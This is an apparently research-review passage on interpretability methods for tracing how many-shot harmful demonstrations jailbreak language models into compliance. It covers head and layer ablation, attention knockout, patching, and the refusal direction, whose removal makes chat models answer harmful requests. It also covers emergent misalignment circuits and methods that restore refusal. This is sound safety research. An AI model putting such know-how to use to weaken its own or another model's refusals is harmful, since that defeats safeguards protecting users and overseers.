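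Yin, Han and Li checked coherence only by reading examples. In one, the user asks how to get around a screening tool, and the altered model explains how to use the tool. The reply is fluent and isn't a refusal, but it seems to answer a different question from the one the user asked.

Gautam and colleagues checked more systematically by testing their ablated models on benign prompts, where behaviour stayed close to normal. Studies that use harmful demonstrations would also need to test the same removals after harmless demonstrations. Heads that carry task information may do so for translation as well as for compliance, and removing them could restore refusals simply by making the model unable to learn from any examples.

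## What removing a layer shows

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads but only 32 layers, so a researcher can remove each layer in turn without choosing heads first. But the results are coarser, and papers use "layer ablation" for interventions that test quite different things.

### Interventions that share the name

If x_ℓ is the residual stream as it enters layer ℓ, then

x_(ℓ+1) = x_ℓ + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

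where a_ℓ is the sum of the heads' outputs and m_ℓ is the output of the MLP, which reads x_ℓ + a_ℓ.

Skipping the whole layer sets both vectors to zero, so the next layer receives x_ℓ unchanged, including everything earlier layers wrote. Skipping layer 16 therefore tests only what layer 16 adds, which may be very little even if the stream at that depth already contains all the model needs to refuse.

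Zeroing only the attention part of a layer stops the layer from moving information between positions. It also changes the input to the MLP in the same layer, so some of the effect may come from the change in that MLP's output. Zeroing only the MLP doesn't affect the layer's own attention heads, but it changes the input to heads in later layers.

Researchers can also stop at a layer and convert the residual stream into token scores, as Halawi and colleagues did for prompts with false demonstrations. This skips all the later layers and tests whether the answer is readable at that layer. If it isn't, the information may still be present in a form that only the later layers can use.

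Another intervention removes one direction from the stream at a layer but leaves the layer itself running:

x̃ = x − (x·v)·v

Here v is a vector of length 1. This deletes whatever all the earlier layers together wrote along v and keeps the rest, and later layers can write along v again. (Forbidding attention to the demonstrations from a certain layer onwards is different again, because it cuts a route between positions and leaves every layer in place.)

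### Opposite verdicts on the same layer

Suppose Heads B and E in the worked example are in the same layer, and Head D, the backup, is in a later one. The table shows what each head adds to the compliance score on the prompt with harmful demonstrations.

| Attention output of the layer | Head B | Head E | Head D | Compliance score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.0 | complies |
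| Set to zero | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | −1.7 | refuses |
| Replaced with its no-demonstration output | 0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | complies |

A researcher who zeroed the layer's attention might conclude that the demonstrations work through this layer, but one who instead inserted the output from a run without demonstrations might conclude that the layer is irrelevant.

Zeroing this layer's attention output tests whether the model can comply without it. The model can't, but much of the loss comes from removing Head E, which carries no information from the demonstrations. Replacing the layer's output with its output from a prompt without demonstrations tests how much of the demonstrations' effect depends on the layer. The score stays above zero. It falls by only 1.5, or 30 percent of the total effect, because Head D again compensates for part of the loss.

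Zeroing the layer's attention can give the same result if the researcher also does it in the run without demonstrations. In that run, it removes only Head E's contribution and lowers the score from −3.0 to −5.2. With attention zeroed in both runs, the demonstrations raise the score from −5.2 to −1.7, an increase of 3.5, which is 1.5 less than in the intact model. The two methods give the same result here because the contributions add up, which they may not do in a real model.

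None of these results shows which heads matter. Zeroing Head E alone makes the model refuse and zeroing Head B alone doesn't, but a researcher who had only removed the layer could not know that. A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads. If some increase compliance and others reduce it, removing the layer could change nothing even though several of its heads matter.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) shows how much heads in the same layers can differ. It studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful advice in one narrow field starts giving harmful answers in others. Haseeb and Tahir trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and picked five heads in each. They then replaced the outputs of those heads with the outputs of the original model's heads on the same text.

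| Training data | Misaligned answers, nothing replaced | Five chosen heads replaced | Random heads from the same layers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, with 16 replies to each, but in every version the chosen heads reduced misalignment more than any of the ten random sets did. The replies did not become less coherent. In the financial and sports versions, at least, the effect clearly comes from particular heads and not from their layers as a whole.

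The layer where an effect is easiest to see may also not be the one that produces it. Haseeb and Tahir chose attention heads by how far each one moved the residual stream at layer 23 towards a direction associated with misaligned answers. They searched only earlier layers, and the heads they chose were in layers 17 to 22. They point out that layer 23 is a convenient place to measure the direction, but not necessarily where the misalignment first arises.

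### How later layers make up for a missing one

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of measuring a layer's importance. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". First, they calculated how much each layer's attention part or MLP directly added to the score of the model's preferred next token. Second, they replaced that part's output at the last position with its output on other prompts and measured how far the score fell.

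For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since the replacement can also disrupt later layers. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recalculated the direct contribution of every later layer after each ablation. In one example, removing the attention output of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute much more than usual. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

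The late MLPs also responded, lowering the preferred token's score less than usual when the attention output that promoted that token was missing. Both responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70 percent of the lost score. At that rate, if a layer's attention directly adds 2.0, removing it would lower the score by only about 0.6. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a linear function of the lost contribution explained 92 percent of its variance.

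As with single heads, a small effect understates the layer's contribution if a backup takes over, but not if later MLPs normally cancel part of that contribution. McGrath and colleagues found that changes in attention mattered more after ablations of early layers, while at layer 23 nearly all of the model's response to the ablation came from the MLPs. A small effect may therefore reflect a layer's contribution more accurately about two thirds of the way through the model than earlier on.

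McGrath and colleagues trained their model without dropout, so Wang and colleagues' suggestion that dropout causes backup behaviour can't be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks parts of a network and so rewards redundancy. They studied only whole layers and tested only factual recall, so their results don't show how strong the effect is for refusal, or after a long prompt full of demonstrations.

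Layers also respond to each other when no layer has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vector each layer adds with the vector the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the vectors from neighbouring layers tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If the two vectors are equally long, the next layer cancels about a fifth of what the first one added. Layers further apart showed no such opposition on average, and GPT-2 and the Phi models didn't show it even between neighbours.

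To test whether one layer causes the next layer's response, they scaled the first layer's contribution up or down before it reached the next layer. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer's output pointed in the same direction as the missing vector, and this effect was strongest in the earlier layers. They caution that such extreme settings put the model in states that never occur in normal use, and that this compensation may be separate from the ordinary correction.

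The next layer also corrected selectively, reversing the first layer's contribution almost entirely along many of its main output directions and strengthening it along others. Ablating a layer removes both the content that the next layer would strengthen and the content it would delete anyway. Patrawala and colleagues also counted about one more correction per token for every extra 1,000 tokens of context. If this holds for many-shot prompts, results from short prompts may be a poor guide to how the same layer behaves after hundreds of demonstrations.

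### Why the first layer is different

Compensation helps explain why language models work surprisingly well with layers missing. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers and swapped adjacent ones without retraining the models. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy, and those with more layers were more robust.

Another reason is that the residual stream carries information past the missing layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) compares this with earlier work on image-recognition networks, which tolerated deletions when information could bypass each layer but not otherwise. In the paper's own test on language models, deleting any single layer except the first made predictions only very slightly worse.

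These averages don't help much in predicting how compliance will change. Whether a model refuses or answers depends heavily on the first few tokens of its reply. If one token in a thousand in some test text decided this choice, deleting a layer could reverse the choice every time and lower accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points. But a model that keeps 72 percent of its accuracy has lost more than a quarter of its correct predictions and may be unable to write a useful answer to anything.

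The first layer matters so much because every other layer depends on it. Lad and colleagues describe the first stage of processing as combining nearby tokens into representations that reflect their context, for example by joining the pieces of a word. During training, the later layers always receive a stream that includes the first layer's contribution, so removing that layer gives them input unlike anything they were trained on.

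McGrath and colleagues found the same dependence with factual prompts. Removing an early layer lowered the score a lot, even though early layers added almost nothing to it directly, so nearly all of the damage came through later layers. Very late layers had only direct effects, because few layers came after them. If removing the first layer restored refusals after harmful demonstrations, the model might have stopped recognising the demonstrations, the request, the markers between turns or the words themselves. The restored refusals would therefore be almost no evidence about how demonstrations cause compliance.

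### Refusals that vanish into gibberish

Kwon ran into this problem when looking for the parts of a model that produce refusals. As a check within a broader study of prefilled answers, Kwon zeroed attention heads one at a time while the model replied to harmful requests. The main ablations used Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers of 12 heads each. The refusal rate stayed at 100 percent whichever of the 336 heads was zeroed.

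A result this uniform could mean that refusal is very robust or that the code isn't working. Researchers usually make such changes with a hook, a short function that alters a layer's output as the model runs. A hook in the wrong place may do nothing and produce no error message. Kwon suspected this had happened and tried a larger change, zeroing the entire attention output of one layer. The model still refused every request, so both explanations remained possible.

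Kwon then compared the next-token scores with and without the hook. Removing a single head moved the vector of scores by a distance of about 23, and removing all the attention in layer 12 moved it by about 123. The hook was therefore working, and the refusals had continued even though the intervention changed the scores.

This positive control rules out a hook that does nothing, but it doesn't show that the test was sensitive. Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens, so a length of 123 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.3 in each token's score, and a length of 23 to about 0.06. Some scores may have changed much more, but a firm refusal could easily persist after changes of the typical size. Kwon also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so the sweep can't show whether the 336 heads contribute nothing or each contribute a little.

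When Kwon removed the attention parts cumulatively, starting from the first layer, refusals disappeared at the first step because the model's replies had become meaningless. Kwon read the replies and found strings such as "silly silly noble glorious", which counted as non-refusals because they contain no refusal phrase. With the attention removed from every layer, the model gave the same meaningless reply to every prompt, harmful or harmless.

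Kwon therefore requires more than a lower refusal rate. Removing refusal counts as selective only if the model starts to answer harmful requests coherently and does not deteriorate to a similar degree on harmless ones. None of the head or layer ablations met this standard. By the same standard, an ablation that lowers compliance after harmful demonstrations would have to produce coherent refusals, since gibberish also lowers compliance.

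Kwon repeated the layer test on Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model with heavier safety training, zeroing the attention part of each of its 40 layers in turn. Refusals fell from 100 to 69 percent when the first layer's attention was zeroed, but stayed close to 100 percent for every other layer. Zeroing the first layer's attention also made the replies repetitive. They scored 0.69 on a rough measure of coherence, while this model's replies scored as high as 0.94 elsewhere in the study.

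The test used only 16 requests, however, so the 69 percent means 11 refusals. If removing a layer turned one refusal in ten into an answer on average, the model would still refuse all 16 requests about 19 percent of the time. The experiment is good evidence that no single attention layer controls refusal, but weak evidence against smaller contributions. Patrawala and colleagues found no correction between neighbouring layers in the Phi models, so such correction probably didn't protect these refusals.

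Kwon did not remove any MLPs. This is an important gap because Weng and colleagues found that MLPs promoted the opening words of a refusal more than attention did. Zhou and colleagues did break refusal by disabling one head, but they used a different model and a stronger intervention than zeroing the head's output.

These ablations used no demonstrations, but they still rule out the possibility that demonstrations work in Qwen2.5-1.5B by silencing a single head on which refusal depends. Demonstrations could still weaken many heads at once, or make a head's output promote compliance, an effect that zeroing the head doesn't reproduce.

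### Removing a harm direction at one layer

In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) found a much larger effect when they removed a single direction from the residual stream. For each layer, they identified the direction that best separates harmful from harmless prompts at the last token, accounting for variation within each group. On harmful prompts, the stream's component along this direction was almost zero for about the first eight layers, then grew steadily. On harmless prompts, it stayed near zero on average.

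The experiment compared removing the direction at the layer where the component grew most, typically between layers 14 and 18, with removing it at layers 4 and 30. It used 200 jailbreak prompts that the models normally refused. The table shows the refusal rates.

| Where they removed the direction | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 94.5% | 93.0% |
| Layer 4 | 89.0% | 90.5% |
| Layer of steepest growth | 61.0% | 58.5% |
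| Layer 30 | 88.0% | 86.5% |

Removal at the steepest layer lowered the refusal rate by about 34 percentage points in both models. The paper's text gives the smaller drops as 5 to 8 points, but they are 2.5 to 6.5 points when calculated from its table. The smallest drop is a difference of five prompts and could easily be due to chance.

Mohammad and Bayazıt conclude that the steepest layer is where the model's safety behaviour is determined. The same pattern could arise without any such layer. Suppose every layer from the ninth onwards adds 0.5 along a single harm direction, and layers 17 to 24 read the total and produce a refusal. After layer 16 the total is 4. Removing the direction at layer 4 deletes nothing, because no layer has written along it yet. Removing it after layer 16 deletes all 4 just before layers 17 to 24 read the total. Removing it at layer 30 deletes even more, but by then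 those layers have already produced the refusal. The effect is therefore largest in the middle, although layer 16 adds no more than its neighbours.

This would also explain why Kwon could remove a whole attention layer without affecting refusal. In the example, skipping layer 16 leaves 3.5 of the 4, while removing the direction at the same depth leaves none. The two studies used different models and prompts, so they are only roughly comparable, but their results don't contradict each other.

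The controls for the direction experiment are fairly limited. Mohammad and Bayazıt don't report removing a random direction at the steepest layer, which would show how much refusal falls when any direction is removed there. Removing the harm direction at layer 4 is a poor substitute, because the stream has almost no component along it at that layer. Layer 30 is a better control, since the component is large by then and removing it still had little effect. A judge model classified the first 50 tokens of each reply. The paper describes the replies as coherent but doesn't measure their coherence, and the gibberish in Kwon's results shows why a measurement is needed.

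Even with better controls, the experiment would show that refusal depends on this direction, which doesn't mean that harmful demonstrations act on it. Deleting the component has the same weakness as zeroing the layer that contains Heads B and E, since it also removes whatever is there without the demonstrations. The closer test would start from the run with harmful demonstrations and set the component to its value after matched benign ones:

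x̃ = x + (c − x·v)·v

where c is the value of x·v in the benign run. If the demonstrations had left this component unchanged, the intervention would do nothing and the model would go on complying, however much its refusals depend on the direction in other circumstances.

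## Cutting and patching the route from demonstrations to answer

Removing a head or a layer stops everything it does, including functions unrelated to the demonstrations. Researchers can instead cut only the connections between chosen tokens, leaving every component running, or copy an internal state from one run into another. Both methods test routes more directly, but some of their results follow from the transformer architecture and would be the same regardless of the mechanism.

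### Attention knockout

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, proposed attention knockout to study how models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". On a many-shot prompt, the method would have four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt with harmful demonstrations and record the compliance score.
2. Choose the positions to cut off (such as the last one), the positions they may no longer attend to (the demonstrations), and a set of layers.
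3. Run the prompt again. In every head of those layers, replace the query-key score of each forbidden pair with minus infinity before the softmax.
4. Compare the two compliance scores, and repeat for other positions and layers.

Geva and colleagues blocked the last position's attention to parts of the prompt, over windows of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject, such as "Beats Music", lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the rest of the sentence lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, mostly in earlier layers. So different parts of a prompt can affect the last position at different depths.

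A cut with no effect is harder to interpret, because the information may have crossed in an earlier layer or may travel through a third position. In these models, the last token of the subject collected information before passing it on. By the upper layers, close to half of the 50 words that its state most strongly suggested were related to the subject, and early MLPs had supplied most of that information.

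### What the softmax does with blocked attention

The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so a forbidden token gets a weight of exactly zero. But the softmax still makes the remaining weights add up to 1, and each of them grows:

α′_ij = α_ij / (1 − m_i)

Here m_i is the head's attention mass on the forbidden tokens before the cut. (In later layers, the queries and keys may change too.) Head A in the worked example puts 0.80 of its attention on the demonstrations, so blocking them would multiply its weight on every other token by five.

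In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) instead blocked attention by setting the weights themselves to zero. This leaves the other weights unchanged, so they add up to less than 1, which never happens in normal use.

The choice can change the result. Suppose a head gives 0.80 of its attention to the demonstrations, 0.10 to the request and 0.10 to the first token. It copies nothing relevant from the demonstrations, but each unit of attention to the request lowers the compliance score by 2, so the head normally contributes −0.2. Zeroing its attention weights on the demonstrations leaves that contribution unchanged. Setting the pre-softmax scores for the demonstrations to minus infinity raises the request's weight to 0.50, which changes the contribution to −1.0.

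The second result isn't necessarily an error. Demonstrations might raise compliance partly by drawing attention away from the request, as Hu and colleagues suggest, and knockout would reverse both that effect and the copying. If knockout restored refusals and zeroing the weights didn't, the shift in attention would be a likely explanation. Benign demonstrations of the same length would need the same test.

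### Cutting connections in the worked example

In the worked example, the compliance score is −3.0 without demonstrations and +2.0 with them. Heads A and B take their information directly from the demonstrations at the final token. Head C takes it from the request tokens, which received it in earlier layers. The backup, Head D, must be able to read the request tokens as well, because it still works when the final token cannot attend to the demonstrations. Leaving aside any change from the rescaling, the cuts have these effects:

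| Tokens that can no longer attend to the demonstrations, in any layer | Heads that lose their information | Compliance score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.0 | complies |
| The final token | A and B | 0.4 | complies |
| The request tokens before it | C and D | −0.4 | refuses |
| All tokens after the demonstrations | A, B, C and D | −3.0 | refuses |

The first cut removes 2.6 from the score, and Head D adds back 1.0. The remaining 3.4 of the total effect of 5.0 arrives through the request, so the model still complies even though its final token gives the demonstrations no attention. A researcher who tried only this cut might wrongly conclude that attention to the demonstrations doesn't matter.

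The complete cut in the last row would give −3.0 regardless of what the heads did, because it leaves no way for the demonstrations' content to reach the answer. Setting the attention scores to minus infinity also makes the rescaled weights match those the model would have had without the demonstrations, apart from any effect of the request's later position in the prompt. The complete cut is a good check that the code works, but only partial cuts can distinguish one route from another.

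### When a model no longer needs its examples

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) cut attention by layer instead of by position. They gave four models example translations between English and French, followed by a new sentence to translate. From a chosen layer to the last one, they added minus infinity to every query-key score for the examples, so that neither the new sentence nor the translation could attend to them. They moved the starting layer up one layer at a time and measured translation quality at each.

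When the mask began in the early layers, the models translated almost nothing. In the middle layers, starting the mask slightly later improved the translations sharply, sometimes by more than 20 points of BLEU, which measures similarity to a reference translation. When the mask started later still, quality levelled off near its normal value. The two Llama-7B models reached this plateau at around layers 13 to 18 of 32, depending on the direction of translation. BLOOM reached it at around layers 15 to 20 of 30, and GPT-Neo only at about layer 25 of 32. The chat version of Llama did not differ noticeably from the base version.

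To test whether late attention had stopped mattering in general, Sia and colleagues masked the whole input, including the sentence to be translated. GPT-Neo and the Llama models then never returned to their normal quality, so they still relied on the sentence long after they could do without the examples.

These results are among the strongest reasons to distrust attention maps averaged over layers. If a 32-layer model reaches the plateau at layer 15, its heads could keep attending heavily to the examples for more than half of its layers with little effect on the translation. That later attention may have no function, or it may be a backup that would matter if the earlier route failed. Blocking attention to the examples only before layer 15 would help distinguish these possibilities.

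Harmful compliance may not follow the same timing as translation, because harmful demonstrations have to overcome a trained refusal, while every example in a translation prompt supports one task. The experiment would be easy to repeat on many-shot prompts, with benign demonstrations as the comparison.

### Tokens that gather information from an example

Wang, Li and colleagues studied GPT2-XL and GPT-J on classification prompts in which a label such as "Positive" follows each example text. They hypothesized that information from the examples collects at the labels in early layers and moves from the labels to the final token in later layers.

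They tested the first part by preventing the labels from attending to any earlier text. This changed many of the models' predictions when done in the first five layers, but had little effect in the last five. Isolating random non-label words also had little effect. This is direct evidence that the labels collect information in the early layers that the models' predictions depend on.

The evidence for the second part is mostly correlational. In the deeper layers, the final token's attention to each label predicted the model's answer with an AUC of nearly 0.8. But replacing the full examples with stored internal states from the labels made the models 1.8 times faster with only a small loss of performance. So those states contain most of what the models use from the examples, although the result doesn't show which heads retrieve it.

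In a harmful demonstration, information might gather at the first word of the reply or at the markers around it. This makes attention to these tokens harder to interpret, since a marker could be an attention sink with almost no content or could hold a summary of the exchange before it. Measuring the vectors copied from the markers would help distinguish these cases, as would preventing the markers from attending to their own demonstrations in the early layers.

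### Activation patching and path patching

Blocking attention tests whether a connection matters, while activation patching tests what the internal state at a chosen place can do. To apply it to demonstrations, a researcher would:

1. Run the model on the request after harmful demonstrations and record its internal states.
2. Run it on the same request after the comparison context and record those states too.
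3. Repeat one of the runs, replacing a chosen state with the state from the other run at the same request token and layer.
4. Let all later layers compute as usual and record the compliance score.

The demonstrations in the two prompts don't align token by token, but the request is identical in both, so its positions do.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Chameleons*, used patching and knockout together on two competing routes. They put an irrelevant sentence about the Honda Civic before a question about the original language of a film, and Llama-3 8B answered "Japanese" instead of "French". To trace the two routes, they added random noise to the words of either the sentence or the question, then restored one state at a time and measured

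restoration effect = log P(answer | state restored) − log P(answer | noise everywhere)

Both routes were active whichever answer the model gave, and the stronger route determined that answer. Information from the irrelevant sentence reached the final token starting at about layer 17. Zhang and Nanda's warning about noise applies here, since noise can disrupt attention heads as well as remove information.

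The knockout test is therefore a useful second source of evidence. In 1,000 cases where the model had given the answer suggested by the irrelevant sentence, Cheng and colleagues blocked attention to that sentence in two layers. The average probability of the suggested answer fell from 25.5 to 13.1 percent, and 465 of the answers switched to one based on the question. Blocking attention to the sentence in two random layers lowered the probability by 4.5 points, so about a third of the effect was not specific to the chosen layers. Harmful demonstrations might compete with a harmful request in a similar way, but this experiment involved no refusals.

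Path patching tests a single connection, from a sending head to a receiving one. The study of the name task in GPT-2 small used it to find the heads that direct the Name Movers. It has three steps:

1. Record every head's output on both prompts.
2. Run the prompt with harmful demonstrations, but give the sending head its output from the comparison prompt. Hold the other heads at their recorded values, so that the change can't travel through them, and record what the receiving head now computes.
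3. Run the same prompt once more with only the receiving head's output changed to that value, and let everything after it respond.

Suppose one early head in the worked example brings the demonstrations' information to the request tokens. Replacing its output everywhere keeps that information from both Head C and Head D, and the score falls to −0.4. Changing only the path from the early head to Head C lowers the score by 2.4, but Head D can still read the information at the request tokens and adds 1.0, so the score is 0.6. The difference between the two results shows that Head D, the backup, also depends on the early head.

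The drawback is that there are many paths to test. Llama-3.1-8B has about 508,000 pairs of heads in different layers, and a path may run through more than two heads. Researchers therefore usually start from the answer and work backwards, following only the strongest connections.

### Task vectors and function vectors

Patching can also test whether a model compresses its examples before using them. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, concluded that models often compress the whole set of examples into a single task vector, which then controls how the model processes the new input.

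*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) gives a typical procedure. The researchers ran a model on 100 prompts, each with 60 examples of one task, and extracted a vector for each layer. They inserted each vector at the last token of new prompts with no examples, measured accuracy over 100 such prompts, and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy. Since the vector comes from prompts with other inputs, it can't simply contain the answer to the new prompt. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed only if it gives nearly the same accuracy as real examples and higher accuracy than no examples.

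The function vectors in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* are similar, but they combine the average outputs of a few attention heads that have large causal effects. Adding such a vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task without examples.

In *From Compression to Expansion*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured the compression directly. At each layer, they divided how much the last token's state varied between prompts for the same task by how far apart the states for different tasks were. This ratio fell through the early layers and rose again in the later ones. Task vectors worked best at the layer where the ratio was lowest, and the answer became readable only after that layer. This fits the plateau that Sia and colleagues found, since attending to the examples again matters less once the model has summarised them.

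These experiments show that a compressed state can be sufficient for harmless tasks. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the model forms this state as a weighted sum of the examples, but describes the mechanism as poorly understood.

A compliance vector would need a stricter test than a translation vector. The correct translation differs for each word, but compliant answers to many requests begin similarly. A vector that carried only the word "Sure" could therefore pass unless the test covered whole replies.

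### The refusal direction and activation drift

Compressed demonstrations could raise compliance by weakening a signal that produces refusals. The best-known candidate is the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average internal states on harmful and harmless requests. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that removing this direction throughout the residual stream made chat models answer harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones. But jailbreaks don't necessarily act on it. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) cites one study in which models still represented the request as harmful in 90 percent of successful jailbreaks, and another in which harmfulness and refusal had separate representations.

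Chen and colleagues recorded the last token's internal state for a fixed harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful demonstrations in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They plotted these states along the two directions in which isolated harmful and harmless requests varied most. With more demonstrations, the states moved steadily from the harmful region to the harmless one.

The last token's state must drift somewhat if the model goes from refusing to complying, because the model's first word depends on that state. The direction of the drift is more informative, but sixteen benign demonstrations might move the state the same way. Neither the plot nor the accompanying theory tests whether the drift causes compliance. A researcher could test this by adding the same shift to the bare request to see whether the model complies, or by removing it while the demonstrations are still in the prompt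 to see whether the model refuses.

The theory holds that harmful demonstrations act like training on harmful examples. For N demonstrations, it gives the shift in the request's state as approximately

ΔZ ≈ −(η/N)·Σ_i g_i

where g_i is the effect on that state of a training step on demonstration i, and η is the size of the step. However, Chen and colleagues define the shifted state as the one that such a step would produce, so the formula describes what would follow if the theory were true. As written, it also averages over the demonstrations, which means that sixteen similar ones would move the state no further than one unless η grew with N.

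Their defence does intervene, but on the prompt, by placing a refusal example after the request. They explain it as adding an opposite shift to the request's state. In a chat model, though, no token can attend to later ones, so text after the request cannot change the state of the request's tokens. If the defence restores refusals, it must do so at later positions, between the request and the reply. The defence is therefore useful evidence about the route, since refusal can apparently return even when the request tokens' states remain as the harmful demonstrations left them.

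### Small changes that restore refusal

Kumar and Ahuja intervened on the internal states behind successful jailbreaks. Their method, LOCA, starts with a jailbreak prompt that the model answers and the plain request that it refuses. It then searches for the smallest set of changes to the internal states that makes the model refuse the jailbreak prompt too. Each change shifts the state at one token along one direction. The directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits internal states into many separate and often interpretable features.

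LOCA scores every combination of a token i and a direction v by

d = (∇KL·v) × ((h_plain − h_jailbreak)·v)

The first factor is how strongly a small move along v would affect the gap between the model's first-token probabilities on the two prompts. The second is how far the jailbreak state has to move along v to match the plain one. If the factors are −0.5 and 3, the predicted change in the gap is −1.5. LOCA makes the change predicted to reduce the gap most, recalculates all the scores and repeats.

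In Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA needed about six changes on average, while two earlier methods often failed even after twenty. LOCA's advantage came from choosing individual tokens and recalculating after each change. Gemma-3-27B needed about nine changes, and only in its later layers. Kumar and Ahuja counted a reply as a refusal when its first token matched that of the original refusal, and they acknowledge that this sometimes misclassifies the whole reply.

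The changes are more realistic than simply pushing the model towards refusal, because each one moves a state towards its value in a run that ended in refusal. However, LOCA selects them from a huge number of candidates because they restore the first token. Six changes can therefore be enough to undo a jailbreak even if the jailbreak didn't work by altering those six features.

The location of LOCA's changes is perhaps more relevant to the route. In an early layer of Llama, the changes were mostly to tokens in the user's message. By the middle of the model, they were more often to the fixed tokens between that message and the reply. This would be consistent with information about refusal moving from the request to the end of the prompt, much as Head C moves information in the worked example.

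The jailbreaks came from 35 methods, so the results don't isolate the effect of demonstrations. LOCA would also need adapting for long prompts, because it matches the plain request to the jailbreak by repeating the request's token states until the lengths are equal. With a 20-token request and a many-shot prompt of 9,660 tokens, it would repeat each state 483 times and match most of the copies to demonstrations. Matching only the final request in the two prompts would make more sense.

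### A blocking test on the residual stream

In their study of consistency training, Gautam and colleagues describe the residual stream as the causal medium through which the training works. They tested this on 32 sycophancy prompts in Gemma-3-4B. They first calculated the average shift that training caused in the output of an attention part or MLP in a middle layer. Then they added that shift to the same output in the untrained model, recorded how much the residual stream changed at a later layer, and repeated the run while subtracting the recorded change there. To measure the result, they used

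mediated fraction = (effect without subtraction − effect with subtraction) / effect without subtraction

The fraction was close to 1 for all four training methods and at every middle layer where they subtracted the change.

Most of this result follows from the architecture. Let x be the normal residual stream at the final token and δ the recorded change. The subtraction gives

(x + δ) − δ = x

The later layers therefore receive exactly the same input as they would without the intervention. Earlier tokens can't carry the effect forward either, because they never attend to the final token. If the researchers added the shift only at the final token, where they took their measurements, the fraction must be 1, apart from rounding errors. A random vector would give the same result, as long as it had some effect to remove. The fraction could be lower only if the researchers also intervened at other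 positions.

In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers took prompts that only the trained model answered correctly and copied that model's residual stream at layer 26 into the untrained model. This recovered 78 percent of the correct answers, while copying from early layers recovered few. Copying the final token's state after the last layer would recover all of them by construction, so the result mainly shows how late in the model the relevant information is in place. Gautam and colleagues say their analysis doesn't establish a complete causal mechanism.

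The same problem would arise with harmful demonstrations. They can affect the first word of the reply only through the final token's residual stream, so blocking their entire effect there would succeed under any hypothesis. Blocking only the component along the refusal direction would be a real test because it could fail.

### How much of the route researchers have traced

None of the studies discussed here has traced the full route from harmful demonstrations to a compliant answer. The cutting experiments used translation, classification and factual questions, and the work on the refusal direction mostly uses requests without demonstrations. Chen and colleagues studied harmful demonstrations but did not intervene on the drift.

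A full trace would have to combine these pieces in one model. A researcher could start with the cuts in the worked example's table, using both harmful and matched benign demonstrations. If cutting off the request tokens removed most of the difference between the two, path patching could identify the heads that carry information to the request and from there to the end of the prompt. Finally, the researcher would set the refusal direction to its value from the benign run and read the replies. If the model still complied, the demonstrations would be working at least partly through something other than that direction.
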